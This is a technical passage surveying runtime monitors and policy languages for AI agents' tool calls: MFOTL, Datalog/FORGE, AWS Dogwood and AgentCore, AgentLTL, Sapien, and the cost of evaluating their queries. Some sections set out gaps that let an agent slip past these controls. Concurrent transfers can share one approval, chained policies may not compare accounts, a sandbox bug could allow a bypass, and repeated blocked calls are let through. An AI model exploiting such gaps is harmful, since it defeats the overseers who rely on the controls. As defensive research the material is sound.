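Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) describes events that carry data and timestamps. Let `looked_up(v)` stand for a successful lookup that returned account `v`:

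```
ALWAYS FORALL v. transfer(v) IMPLIES ONCE[0,3600] looked_up(v)
```

An MFOTL trace is a sequence of small databases with timestamps τ₀ ≤ τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ …. `ONCE[a,b] φ` is true at point i if φ is true at some point j ≤ i with a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b. `φ SINCE[a,b] ψ` is true at i if ψ is true at such a point j and φ is true at every point after j, up to and including i.

In Dogwood, the policy language from Amazon Web Services, the rule grants permission. This version shortens an example by AWS:

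```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Bank___transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
        Action::"Bank___look_up"::response{
            eventResource: resource,
            output.account: context.input.to }
};
permit (principal, action == Action::"Bank___look_up", resource);
```

The Datalog version needs twelve conditions. The MFOTL formula fits on one line only because somebody has already converted the log into `transfer` and `looked_up` events. Dogwood gets its event types from the tools' descriptions.

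The two versions are prone to different mistakes. In Datalog, an author can leave out `Before(o, c)` as easily as in the approval rules. A lookup made after the transfer then gives a negative `t - s`, which passes the test. In MFOTL, an author might write "if there is a transfer to some account, there was once a lookup of some account". That formula accepts the 10:30 transfer to B-42 because the agent had looked up A-17.

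People writing Dogwood policies most often forget the second `permit`, which allows the lookup. AgentCore, the AWS service that enforces these policies, denies anything without a permission, so it would deny the lookup and record an `error` event. The temporal condition looks for a `response` event, so the agent could never transfer anything. Even with both permits, AgentCore may refuse a transfer sent the moment the lookup finishes, because it records the response slightly later.

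To enforce this rule, a monitor has to store only the time of the latest successful lookup for each account, and it can delete that after an hour. Five hundred lookups of three accounts leave three entries. The Datalog rules don't specify which rows the engine can discard, so someone has to work that out separately. AgentCore takes a simpler approach and deletes events once they are 24 hours old, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

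### Rules that create obligations

Another family of monitors has the author decide what to remember. Barringer, Goldberg, Havelund and Sen introduced Eagle in *Rule-Based Runtime Verification* (2004). Eagle has few built-in temporal operators, and users define the others by recursion:

```
max Always(F)     = F and next Always(F)
min Eventually(F) = F or  next Eventually(F)
```

The keywords `max` and `min` set a formula's value when the trace ends, which is true for `Always` (`max`) and false for `Eventually` (`min`). Suppose every payroll read must eventually be logged. After a read, Eagle rewrites the formula into what must hold from the next event onwards, which now includes `Eventually(log(f))`. A log entry makes that part true, and Eagle drops it from the formula. If the run ends first, that part becomes false and Eagle reports a violation.

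Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund presented RuleR, a simpler successor, in *Rule Systems for Run-Time Monitoring* (2007). A RuleR monitor keeps a set of active rules. When an event matches one, that rule determines which rules are active at the next step. Havelund's LogFire, from *Rule-Based Runtime Verification Revisited* (2015), is a Scala library that stores facts until a rule removes them. It uses the Rete algorithm, which keeps partial matches so that the monitor doesn't repeat every join at each event.

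In simplified notation, the payroll obligation looks like this:

```
on payroll_read(f)        -> add MustLog(f)
on log(f), MustLog(f)     -> remove MustLog(f)
on run_end, MustLog(f)    -> error
```

In the earlier run, `MustLog("hr/payroll.csv")` appears at event 5 and disappears at event 9. The bank's rule takes four lines:

```
on looked_up(v) at s, not Fresh(v, _)           -> add Fresh(v, s)
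on looked_up(v) at s, Fresh(v, r), r < s        -> replace r with s
on transfer(v) at t,  not Fresh(v, _)           -> error
on transfer(v) at t,  Fresh(v, s), t - s > 3600 -> error
```

These rules store exactly one time per account, but without `r < s`, the second rule could match the row it had just written and fire forever. Because rules can delete facts, the result may also depend on the order in which the rules fire, whereas Datalog rules give the same answer in any order.

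### Querying traces of ordinary programs

PTQL and PQL applied database ideas to program traces two decades before language-model agents needed monitoring. Goldsmith, O'Callahan and Aiken's *Relational Queries over Program Traces* (2005) treats a running Java program as a set of tables, with rows for method calls and object allocations. A PTQL query looks like SQL and can join a call to another call on the same object. A compiler called Partiqle adds code to the program so that the query runs alongside it. The paper reports using these queries to find performance bugs in the web server Tomcat and IBM's Java class library.

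Martin, Livshits and Lam presented PQL the same year in *Finding Application Errors and Security Flaws Using PQL*. A PQL query looks like a short piece of code that would break the rule. The query for SQL injection matches text that comes from a web request, passes through any number of string operations and reaches the database. A recursive subquery follows the string operations, much as `Tainted` follows dependencies.

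PQL can check a program before it runs by translating a query into Datalog and evaluating it over facts about the source code, including which variables may refer to the same object. This static analysis ignores the order of statements, so it can report sequences that never happen. A runtime monitor then watches only the places where the static analysis found a possible match. Together, the two methods found 206 errors in six large Java applications.

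Only part of this carries over to agents. A model chooses its next call during the run, so there is no source code from which to list the possible sequences. The tools do have source code, so a static query over `secure_archive.py`, the script whose inner steps are missing from VIGIL's trace, could at least find the command that deletes the original file.

### MFOTL monitors

MonPoly monitors MFOTL formulas by treating each part of the formula as a table. Basin, Klaedtke, Müller and Zălinescu describe the method in *Monitoring Metric First-Order Temporal Properties* (2015). A violation of the bank's rule is an account that satisfies `transfer(v) AND NOT ONCE[0,3600] looked_up(v)`, so the monitor subtracts one table from another:

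| Time | `transfer(v)` | `ONCE[0,3600] looked_up(v)` | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | A-17 | A-17 | none |
| 10:30 | B-42 | A-17 | B-42 |
| 11:05 | A-17 | empty | A-17 |

This works only if every table is finite. On its own, `NOT ONCE looked_up(v)` is true of every account number that nobody has looked up, so MonPoly rejects it. Combined with `transfer(v)` using `AND`, it only removes rows from a finite table. For the same reason, Datalog requires every variable in a negated atom to also appear in a positive atom.

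MonPoly also accepts formulas about the future if they have a time limit. For example, it can check "Every payroll read has a log entry within five minutes" by postponing its verdict until the entry arrives or the five minutes have passed. Without the limit, it might wait forever. An inline check can't postpone its verdict this way, so its formulas should use only past operators.

DejaVu, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus introduced in *First-Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs* (2017), allows only past operators and gives a verdict after each event. It assigns a number to each new data value, writes the number in binary and stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions of bits. One bit pattern stands for all the values that haven't appeared yet, so DejaVu can represent "every account except A-17" and accepts negations that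 MonPoly rejects.

The numbers can only be used to check whether two values are equal, so a condition such as "more than $100" needs additional machinery. The original DejaVu also had no time limits, but Havelund and Peled added them later.

### Recursion over data

`ONCE` looks back over any number of events, but plain temporal logic, like the first-order logic that Kamp's theorem ties it to, can't follow a chain of data of arbitrary length. For example, the bank needs a recursive rule to stop payments to any account that has received money from a flagged account, directly or through other accounts.

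The developers of both kinds of monitor later added recursive rules. Havelund and Peled extended DejaVu's logic in *An Extension of LTL with Rules and Its Application to Runtime Verification* (2019) and later work on formulas with data. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues did the same for MFOTL in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022), using VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In both cases a relation may refer to its own values at earlier points:

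```
dirty(y) := flag(y) or PREVIOUS dirty(y)
            or exists x. paid(x, y) and PREVIOUS dirty(x)
```

If the bank flags A, and A then pays B, who then pays C, all three become dirty. If B had paid C before receiving money from A, C should stay clean, because A's money could not have reached it. The obvious Datalog rule, `Dirty(y) :- Paid(x, y), Dirty(x)`, would mark C as dirty in both cases, so it needs a time argument to get the second one right.

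Datalog is better for delegation. Suppose the recorder stores the assistant's grant to the reader before Dana's grant to the assistant. The `May` rules from the previous section still find the whole chain, because they apply to all the grants together. A rule like `dirty` would miss it, because Dana's grant had not arrived when the rule processed the assistant's grant.

### Dogwood in practice

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026. InfoQ describes its operators as macros over a part of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). The interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the event history and adds the result to the request it passes to Cedar, which then decides as usual. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

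Besides `formerly within`, Dogwood has `since within`, which AWS uses for an approval that is good for one transfer:

```
!Action::"Bank___transfer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
since within 1h
Action::"Bank___approve"::response{ eventResource: resource }
```

This condition is true if an approval arrived in the last hour and no transfer has completed since. After one transfer, the next has to wait for a new approval. But two transfers requested at once can both go through on one approval, for the same reason that they can get past a cap on completed payments. Replacing `response` with `request` in the first line doesn't help, because every transfer would then block itself. Having the payment service mark each approval as used would be safer.

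A similar problem affects waiting periods. AWS's rule requiring a one-minute pause between transfers checks for a completed transfer in the last minute. If it checked for a `request` instead, it would forbid transfers permanently.

AWS also chains policies, so that a transfer requires a recent look at the account's history, which requires a recent balance check. Its example doesn't compare account numbers between the steps, so an agent could check one account and pay another unless the policies include a condition like the one in the bank's rule.

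A policy can react to an `error` event. For example, a `forbid` rule can stop transfers for three minutes after a denied balance check, which is useful against an agent that responds to a refusal by trying something else.

AWS allows 25 temporal policies in each policy engine and three temporal operators in each policy, so a permission that requires four earlier steps exceeds the operator limit. Splitting the steps across several `permit` rules doesn't work, because any one of those rules would allow the action. A policy can first run in a mode that only logs its decisions, which is a good way to find such mistakes.

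AgentCore identifies a session by both its ID and the user's identity, so one user's lookup can't authorise another user's transfer, even if both send the same session ID. Requests that pass through a company's own servers must carry a token, or AgentCore can't connect the agent's actions.

AWS warns that Dogwood's open-source reference interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for production. InfoQ reports that a real deployment also needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separation between customers. Another drawback is that Cedar's automated reasoning tools can't analyse temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

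**Strands Box**, AWS's sandbox for agents, uses the Dogwood Local Engine and is currently a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. According to Help Net Security, the sandbox sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent reads customer data, whether the agent used a shell command or a script to read it. However, the history doesn't include reads and writes to files that a user grants directly to the agent. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the design requires trusting more code, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

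In AWS Greenlight, a preview service, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and tool logs, and people approve them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that the service uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and unwanted routes to resources. Greenlight then deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box.

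AWS's Bice cautions in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that a proof covers only the policies and the system the customer has specified and modelled. Analysis of Dogwood's temporal conditions is limited, so a customer should ask which of them a Greenlight proof covers.

### AgentLTL and Sapien

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) scores how well an agent followed a procedure, using constraints that combine temporal operators with quantifiers over values found in the trace. A trace's score is the weighted share of constraints it satisfies. The same constraints can block a call while the agent is running if no later steps could repair the violation. Violations that could still be repaired are judged only when the run ends.

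The bank's rule is awkward to express in AgentLTL. `Before(look_up, transfer)` compares only the first call to each tool, so it would accept the transfer to B-42. `WithinSteps` counts calls instead of minutes, and Elkoussy and Perez place timing constraints outside their current schema. A user could write a custom function that reads timestamps, but that function would then contain most of the rule's logic.

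The experiments tested seven models on procedures made from simple arithmetic tools, with and without blocking. In one setting, the system blocks a violating call and warns the model, but if the model immediately repeats the identical call, the system treats the repeat as deliberate and allows it. This setting raised the scores of five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered the scores of two that already did well. Allowing the repeated call may help a confused model, but it wouldn't stop one that was following an injected instruction. A stricter setting, which ends the run after repeated violations, produced the lowest scores for three of the seven models.

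The score can also serve as a training reward. After a small Qwen model was trained with it, the model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 on the full benchmark, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The reward also included answer correctness, so the gain in correct answers doesn't come from compliance alone.

*Sapien*, from October 2026, describes a system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model produces the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything from outside. The policy is a regular expression over calls, and it can store a call and its result in a variable. For a task with one payment, the bank's rule could be:

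```
look_up* . look_up@b . look_up* .
transfer(to=PREDICATE(same_account))
```

The star means "any number of times", the dot means "followed by", and `@b` stores one lookup. The Python function `same_account` compares the proposed recipient with the account in `b`. If the agent looks up A-17 and then B-42, Sapien tracks both as possible choices for `b`, so it would allow a transfer to either account. The pattern language has no clock, so the one-hour limit would have to go into the Python function.

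Two other features handle requests that a fixed pattern can't. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the policy contains a gap that Sapien fills in after the agent fetches the list. To check something like whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can call a language model that returns yes or no.

Sapien's evaluation assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy allowed any route to the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where simple lists of allowed tools ruled out about half as many. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. The guarantee still depends on the first language model understanding the request, and a vague request leads to a loose policy.

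### Matching the language to the rule

Elkoussy and Perez criticise earlier enforcement systems, including a Datalog-based one by Palumbo and colleagues, for their limited temporal reasoning. The criticism is reasonable as a claim about convenience, but Datalog with positions, timestamps and negation can express the bank's rule exactly. Palumbo and colleagues choose Datalog for FORGE because many policies follow chains, such as taint or a line of managers. They also argue that what may have influenced an action matters more than what came earlier in a log.

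FORGE could still offer temporal operators as a shorthand. It could translate `formerly within 1h` into a dependency and a time comparison, which would remove the risk of forgetting `Before`. `Since` would be harder to add, because FORGE does not order concurrent events. If one agent makes a transfer while another receives an approval, it is unclear whether "no transfer since the approval" holds. For approvals that work only once, the safe choice is to treat the transfer as if it came after the approval.

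| Requirement | Suitable language | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer only to an account looked up in the last hour | MFOTL or Dogwood | Built-in time windows |
| Log every payroll read within five minutes, checked by audit | MFOTL with MonPoly | Future operators with a time limit |
| No outside email influenced by payroll data, through any number of agents | Datalog | Recursion over dependencies |
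| Permission passed from person to agent to agent | Datalog | Finds chains regardless of the order of the grants |
| No payment to an account that has received flagged money | MFOTL or DejaVu with recursive rules | Follows chains in time order |
| Obligations that the author wants to add and cancel explicitly | RuleR or LogFire | Rules control what the monitor remembers |
| A score for how well an agent followed a fixed procedure | AgentLTL | Gives partial credit |
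| Only the calls that one user's request needs | Sapien | Writes a separate policy for each task |

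## Estimating what a query costs

An inline check delays every tool call it evaluates. The delay comes partly from matching rules against facts and partly from running any detectors the rules call. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026), an earlier account of FORGE, warns that without guaranteed termination and efficient evaluation, the monitor itself becomes a denial-of-service risk.

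### Worst cases on paper

Data complexity describes how the computing resources needed to evaluate a fixed set of rules grow with the size of the trace. Combined complexity treats the rules as input too, which matters when customers or a language model can submit new ones. The first two columns of results follow the survey by Dantsin and colleagues.

| Rules | Data | Combined | Combined, with few arguments per relation |
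|---|---|---|---|
| One rule without recursion or negation (a conjunctive query) | in AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Non-recursive rules with negation | in AC⁰ | PSPACE-complete | in Pᴺᴾ |
| Datalog without negation | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Datalog with stratified negation | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | in Pᴺᴾ |

**Data complexity.** A circuit with a polynomial number of gates and a fixed number of layers can solve a problem in AC⁰. Longer traces need wider circuits but not deeper ones, so the work splits well across processors. P-complete problems can also be solved in polynomial time, but the hardest of them probably have to run largely one step after another. Taint is easier to parallelize because its rules are linear. Dantsin and colleagues list linear programs with a single recursive rule among the highly parallelizable ones.

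**Combined complexity.** A conjunctive query can encode the problem of colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. A relation `Differs` stores the six ordered pairs of different colours from red, green and blue, and a rule has one variable per country and one `Differs` atom per shared border. The rule fires exactly when three colours are enough. This problem is NP-complete, and known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory but may also take exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably require it.

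The EXPTIME result depends on relations with many arguments. The proof represents the step count of a simulated computer in binary, with one argument per digit, so 20 arguments are enough to count past a million. Relations in a trace schema rarely have more than five arguments. With that limit, a relation over a database of n values can hold at most n⁵ facts. A list of the derived facts, with the values that made each rule fire, is then a polynomial-size proof that a program can check quickly. Datalog without negation is therefore in NP under this limit, and the map puzzle shows that it is as hard as any problem in NP, since `Differs` has only two arguments.

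A query with negation can depend on the absence of a fact, which has no such proof. An evaluator can still work through the levels in order, solving one NP problem for each possible fact. Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it can get the answer to any NP problem in one step.

### Why polynomial time can be slow

A simple way to evaluate Datalog is to replace each rule's variables with every possible combination of values, then evaluate the resulting variable-free rules. Krötzsch (2015), in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*, notes that the second step takes time linear in the number and length of those rules. A rule with v variables over n values has nᵛ versions, which is polynomial in n for a fixed v but grows quickly as v increases. With 1,000 values, two variables give a million versions and four give a trillion. Practical engines avoid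 most of these combinations, but the number of variables is still a good warning sign that a query may be slow.

Take a pattern with four steps, where `Archive(c)` means that call `c` compresses some files:

```
Pattern(d) :- UntrustedInput(a), SensitiveInput(b), Archive(c),
              ExternalSend(d),
              Before(a, b), Before(b, c), Before(c, d).
```

A trace of 1,000 events has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24, or about 41 billion, combinations of four events taken in the order they occurred. At 100 million combinations a second, testing them all takes about seven minutes. A trace of 2,000 events takes almost two hours.

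One pass from left to right gives the same answers:

1. Find the first untrusted input.
2. Find the first sensitive input after it.
3. Find the first archive call after that.
4. Report every outside email after the archive call.

The pass looks at each event once. It works because each condition, apart from the order, concerns a single step. Anything that could follow a later untrusted input could also follow the first one, so choosing the earliest event never loses a match. If parallel calls share a position, the pass can complete only one step at that position.

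The number of answers also adds to the work a query takes. If the rule returned all four events instead of just the email, it would produce 3.9 billion answers on a trace with 250 untrusted inputs, followed by 250 sensitive inputs, 250 archive calls and 250 outside emails. Returning each email with one example match avoids this.

### Conditions that link the steps

Now suppose the archive must contain the file from step 2. The agent reads payroll file A and then payroll file B, archives B, and emails the archive. The pass has settled on A, so it misses the violation. Other conditions cause similar trouble:

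| Added condition | Why the earliest event may be wrong | What one pass has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 2 and 3 concern the same file | The agent may archive a file it read later | Every sensitive file read after the untrusted input |
| The email comes within ten minutes of the untrusted input | The first input may be too old | For each step, the latest input that could have led to it |
| No approval comes between the sensitive input and the email | An approval may follow the first sensitive input | Progress since the latest approval |
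| Different agents perform steps 2 and 4 | The agent from the first match may also send the email | Two different agents for step 2 |
| Every step depends directly on all the earlier ones | Each choice restricts all the others | Possibly every partial match |

The checker can still handle any one of the first four conditions in a single pass if it keeps a little more information. The last condition rules out a single pass, because on an arbitrary graph it requires finding four events that are all directly linked to one another, and no known algorithm does that in time proportional to the size of the graph.

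### Joins without large intermediate tables

Some rules with shared variables take little compute for a different reason. The next rule matches emails with copies of payroll files attached. `Copy(b, f, g)` means call `b` copies file `f` to `g`, and `Attach(m, g)` means email `m` attaches `g`.

```
Leak(m) :- PayrollFile(f), Copy(b, f, g), Attach(m, g).
```

This rule is acyclic, which means its atoms can be deleted one at a time until only one remains. An atom can be deleted if all the variables it shares with the remaining atoms appear together in one of those atoms. Here `PayrollFile` goes first because `Copy` contains `f`. `Copy` goes next because it now shares only `g`, which `Attach` contains.

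Yannakakis's algorithm from 1981 follows the same order:

1. Keep only the `Copy` rows whose source is a payroll file.
2. Keep only the `Attach` rows whose file is the target of a remaining copy.
3. Return the emails in the remaining `Attach` rows.

Suppose 1,000 calls copy payroll data to the same path and 1,000 emails attach that path. An ordinary join would produce a million pairs before discarding duplicates, while this method never holds more than the original rows. If the answer needs variables from several atoms, a second pass in the opposite direction removes the remaining rows that can't be part of a complete match before the join. The work to list every complete match then grows roughly with the size of the tables plus the number of matches.

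Traces complicate this because order matters. The email should count only if it comes after the copy, but adding `Before(b, m)` creates a cycle: `b` and `g` meet in `Copy`, `g` and `m` in `Attach`, and `m` and `b` in `Before`. Stored as a table, `Before` would also have 499,500 rows for 1,000 events at different positions. Comparing positions takes much less computation because, for each target path, the checker only has to compare each email's position with that of the earliest copy of a payroll file.

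Other cycles have no such trick. This rule finds three agents that pass messages in a ring:

```
Ring(x, y, z) :- Sent(x, y), Sent(y, z), Sent(z, x).
```

Suppose 500 agents report to a coordinator, which sends instructions to 500 others. `Sent` has 1,000 rows and contains no ring. An engine that joins the first two atoms still produces 250,000 pairs, one for each combination of a reporting agent and an instructed agent.

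Atserias, Grohe and Marx bounded the number of matches a join can have, using only the sizes of its tables. If each atom has a non-negative weight, and the weights of the atoms containing each variable add up to at least 1, then the number of matches is at most the product of the table sizes, each raised to the power of its atom's weight. In the ring rule, each variable appears in two atoms, so a weight of ½ for each atom is enough. The bound is then 1,000^½ × 1,000^½ × 1,000^½, or about 31,600. They also proved that some databases reach the smallest such bound, up to a factor that depends only on the rule.

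Worst-case optimal joins keep the running time close to this bound by choosing values for one variable at a time instead of joining two whole tables. In the example, `x` must both send and receive messages, which leaves only the coordinator. Then `y` must have received a message from the coordinator and sent one, which leaves no agent, so the search ends. A rule that returns all four events of the earlier pattern could still be slow with these joins, because its output may contain billions of matches.

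### Following dependencies through a dense graph

Because FORGE links each model response to the model's whole history, its graph grows faster than the trace. Suppose a conversation has 500 model responses, each followed by one tool output, and the model always receives the full history. The first response has no predecessors, the second has two, the third has four, and so on. The graph then has 249,500 edges into responses and 500 into outputs, for a total of 250,000.

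The cost of following those edges depends on what the recursive relation stores:

| Relation | Facts derived, at most | Ways to apply the recursive rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Tainted(e)` | 1,000 | up to 250,000 |
| `Reaches(e, d)` | 499,500 | about 83 million |

The recursive rule for `Tainted` has two variables and needs to consider each edge only once. The rule `Reaches(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, x), Reaches(x, d)` has three, and it derives the same pair again for almost every event between `e` and `d`. On average, it derives each pair more than 160 times, although the relation stores it only once.

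If the policy concerns one candidate action, the checker can search backwards from that action, using each edge at most once. Some Datalog engines can automatically rewrite the rules to do this. Another option is to store fewer edges. In a conversation where the model always receives everything so far, linking each event to the one before it gives the same `Reaches` relation with 999 edges. These links would be inaccurate for an agent that drops old messages from its history, and they would change the results of rules that use direct dependencies.

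### When a detector dominates

Evaluating a rule may take well under a millisecond, while a detector that runs a neural network can take much longer. One of Invariant Labs' sample rules blocks an outside email if an earlier tool output contains personal data, and it lists the personal-data detector before the test for `send_email`. Suppose one detector call takes 50 milliseconds and a run has 40 tool calls. The first 39 each return an output without personal data, and the last is the only outside email and has no output.

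| Evaluation method | Detector calls | Detector time |
|---|---|---|
| Detector first, recheck the whole trace before every tool call, store nothing | 10,660 | 8.9 minutes |
| Detector first, check only the pending call each time, store nothing | 780 | 39 seconds |
| Detector first, store the result for each output | 39 | 1.95 seconds |
| Email test first | 39 | 1.95 seconds |
| Email test first, in a run with no outside email | 0 | 0 |

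The counts assume that the engine follows the written order. In the first row, each check tests every pair of an output and a later call, and runs the detector again for each pair. If each of the 40 rule evaluations took 0.2 milliseconds, they would take 8 milliseconds in total. Even with the email test first, the detector would account for over 99% of the time.

A checker can run the detector on each output as it arrives and store the result. This adds 50 milliseconds per output, but every result is ready when the agent proposes an email. If the checker instead waits until the agent proposes an email, it adds no time to runs without one, but then has 39 outputs to examine at once. It could run those detector calls in parallel. Storing the results also avoids running the detector again on the same outputs when the agent proposes a second email.

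FORGE's privacy rule for the four assistants runs three quick tests before it calls a language model. They check that the action delivers a response, that the requester isn't the private assistant and that the target is. If only 10 of 1,000 actions in a day passed these tests and each model call took a second, the daily time spent on model calls would fall from almost 17 minutes to 10 seconds.

When a rule has several detectors, a good order depends on how long each one takes and how often it passes an action on to the next. If a detector takes time t and passes a share p of actions, the detectors should run in increasing order of t / (1 − p), assuming that their results are independent. For example, a classifier might take 50 milliseconds and pass 10% of actions, while a language model takes 1,000 milliseconds and passes 1%. The ratios are about 56 and 1,010, so the classifier should run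 first. That order takes 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1,000 for the reverse order.

As Dantsin and colleagues point out, the order of atoms in a pure rule doesn't affect its meaning. An engine may therefore reorder them and run an expensive detector earlier than the query's author intended. This can be avoided by using ordinary rules to select the candidates first, then running the detector on them outside the engine. Keeping the detector outside the engine also protects termination.

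### FORGE's measurements

Palumbo and colleagues measured how long FORGE takes to authorise actions in the airline part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They chose eight tasks covering bookings, changes, cancellations and some longer sequences of reads and refusals. GPT-5.2 played the agent and Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer. They ran between 1 and 32 agents at once.

| Measurement | Result | What it includes |
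|---|---|---|
| Median server time, 32 agents | 0.19 ms | Rule evaluation, waiting for graph updates, queuing |
| Median client time, 32 agents | 0.72 ms | The above, plus instrumentation, network transport and contention in Python |
| Throughput on replay | about 24,000 decisions per second | Repeated requests against a fixed graph |

The throughput test used 998 recorded requests from 128 sessions, replayed 100 times per trial over 64 connections. The graph was already loaded and did not change. The result therefore excludes graph updates, model calls and the tools' own running time. A live system that keeps receiving events may make fewer decisions in the same time.

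These figures support the claim that FORGE adds little delay in short customer-service sessions. The 998 requests average fewer than eight per session, and the test doesn't cover runs with hundreds or thousands of tool calls. Palumbo and colleagues don't give trace lengths or graph sizes for the test. They say that reusing earlier results would help FORGE scale to long tasks, but leave this to future work. The sub-millisecond medians are also too short to include a typical language-model call, so they don't apply to policies that need one, like the privacy rule.

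Under the earlier assumptions, a conversation with eight model responses and eight tool outputs has 64 edges, and the conversation with 500 of each has about 3,900 times as many. If FORGE's server time grew in proportion to the number of edges, it would rise from 0.19 milliseconds to about 0.7 seconds. The real time could be much lower, because part of the 0.19 milliseconds is fixed overhead, or much higher if a rule computes the whole `Reaches` relation. A team can find out by timing its own rules on traces of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 events. If the time doubles at each step, that suggests linear growth, and if it quadruples, that suggests quadratic growth.

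Refusing an action can add much more time to a run than checking it does. In the MALADE trials, FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 runs, and the retries raised the mean running time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, about three seconds for each blocked request. In the email test with injected instructions, the toxic-flow policy raised the mean time per scenario from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of that increase to extra model calls after refusals. For short runs like these, clearer denial messages that help the agent recover in one attempt may save more time than faster rules.

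## Choosing a Datalog engine

Much of the work on fast Datalog engines came from program analysis, which examines a program's code without running it to find out what could happen in any run. The amount of data can be huge. For the web server Tomcat, an analysis described by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowLog*, derives almost five million facts for a single relation. The rules are close relatives of the taint rules for traces:

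```
TaintedVar(x) :- UserInput(x).
TaintedVar(x) :- Assign(x, y), TaintedVar(y).
```

`Assign(x, y)` means the program contains the line `x = y`. Replacing variables with events and `Assign` with `DependsOn` gives the recursive rule for `Tainted`.

Programs also pass data through memory, so the analysis has to know which locations each pointer may refer to. This is called points-to analysis. The first two rules below come from a version for C programs by Ketsman and Koutris (2022), in *Modern Datalog Engines*, and the other two add taint:

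```
PointsTo(p, b) :- AddressOf(p, b).                // p = &b
PointsTo(q, b) :- Assign(q, p), PointsTo(p, b).   // q = p

TaintedVar(b) :- Store(p, y), PointsTo(p, b), TaintedVar(y).  // *p = y
TaintedVar(x) :- Load(x, q), PointsTo(q, b), TaintedVar(b).   // x = *q
```

Suppose a program contains `p = &b; q = p; *p = s; t = *q`, and `s` holds a user's text. Both pointers refer to `b`, so taint passes from `s` to `b` to `t`, although no line assigns `s` to `t`. Two agents that share a file under different paths create the same problem in a trace. A relation that links each path to its file would solve it, just as a relation that links each pointer to its variable does for the program.

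### Techniques from program analysis

**Binary decision diagrams.** Whaley and Lam's *Cloning-Based Context-Sensitive Pointer Alias Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* distinguishes different uses of the same Java method by making a copy of the method for every chain of calls that leads to it. A program often has 10¹⁴ such chains, too many to store as rows. Their engine, bddbddb, writes values in binary and stores each relation as a binary decision diagram, the structure DejaVu uses for sets of data values.

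If each of a trace's 1,024 events depends on all the earlier ones, a table of these dependencies has 523,776 rows. A binary decision diagram can represent them by comparing two ten-bit positions. This takes 29 nodes if the diagram tests their bits alternately, starting with the leading bits, but more than a thousand if it tests all the bits of one position first. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so bddbddb uses heuristics. Irregular dependencies would compress less well than these.

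**Optimised rules.** Doop is a set of points-to analyses for Java written in Datalog. It originally ran on LogicBlox, a proprietary engine. Rules like Doop's can be fast or slow depending on the order of their joins. This one, slightly simplified, handles a program that reads a field of an object:

```
VarPointsTo(h, to) :- LoadField(base, f, to), VarPointsTo(o, base),
                      FieldPointsTo(h, f, o).
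```

Starting the join from `LoadField` limits the work to fields the program reads. When Yu and colleagues deliberately joined the other two relations first, one join turned 8.36 million input rows into 403 million. Restoring the better order cut the running time from 6.5 to 2.2 seconds for Tomcat and from 220 to 9.8 seconds for another program, fop. For a trace rule, the equivalent is to start from the candidate action.

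**Compilation.** Soufflé translates Datalog rules into C++ code made of nested loops. The toxic-flow rule becomes something like this:

```
for each a in ExternalSend:
    if a is in Tainted and a is in HasSecret:
        add a to Violation
```

**Automatic index selection.** These loops are fast only if the engine can find matching rows without reading whole tables. An index keeps rows in sorted order for this purpose. Doop's users had to choose indexes by hand, whereas Soufflé chooses them automatically. Suppose a policy searches `Arg(c, n, v)` in five ways:

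| Known columns | Example |
|---|---|
| `c` | All arguments of call 8 |
| `c`, `n` | The recipient of call 8 |
| `c`, `n`, `v` | Whether call 8 has a given recipient |
| `n` | Every path used in any call |
| `n`, `v` | Every call that uses a given path |

An index sorted by `c`, then `n`, then `v` serves the first three searches, because their known columns come first in the order. An index sorted by `n`, then `v` serves the other two. Starting with an index sorted by `n`, then `c`, then `v` would be worse, because it leaves two searches that each need their own index, for a total of three indexes.

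To find the minimum number of indexes, Soufflé pairs searches with larger ones that include all their columns. Each search can be the smaller one in at most one pair and the larger one in at most one other. Every pair saves one index, so Soufflé looks for as many pairs as possible. The example allows three pairs, so its five searches need two indexes. *Optimal On The Fly Index Selection in Polynomial Time* (Jordan, Scholz and Subotić, 2017) shows that this version of the problem can be solved efficiently, although choosing indexes for databases in general is intractable. *Automatic Index Selection for Large-Scale Datalog Computation* (Subotić, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) reports that building the method into Soufflé made large programs run up to twice as fast and use up to six times less memory.

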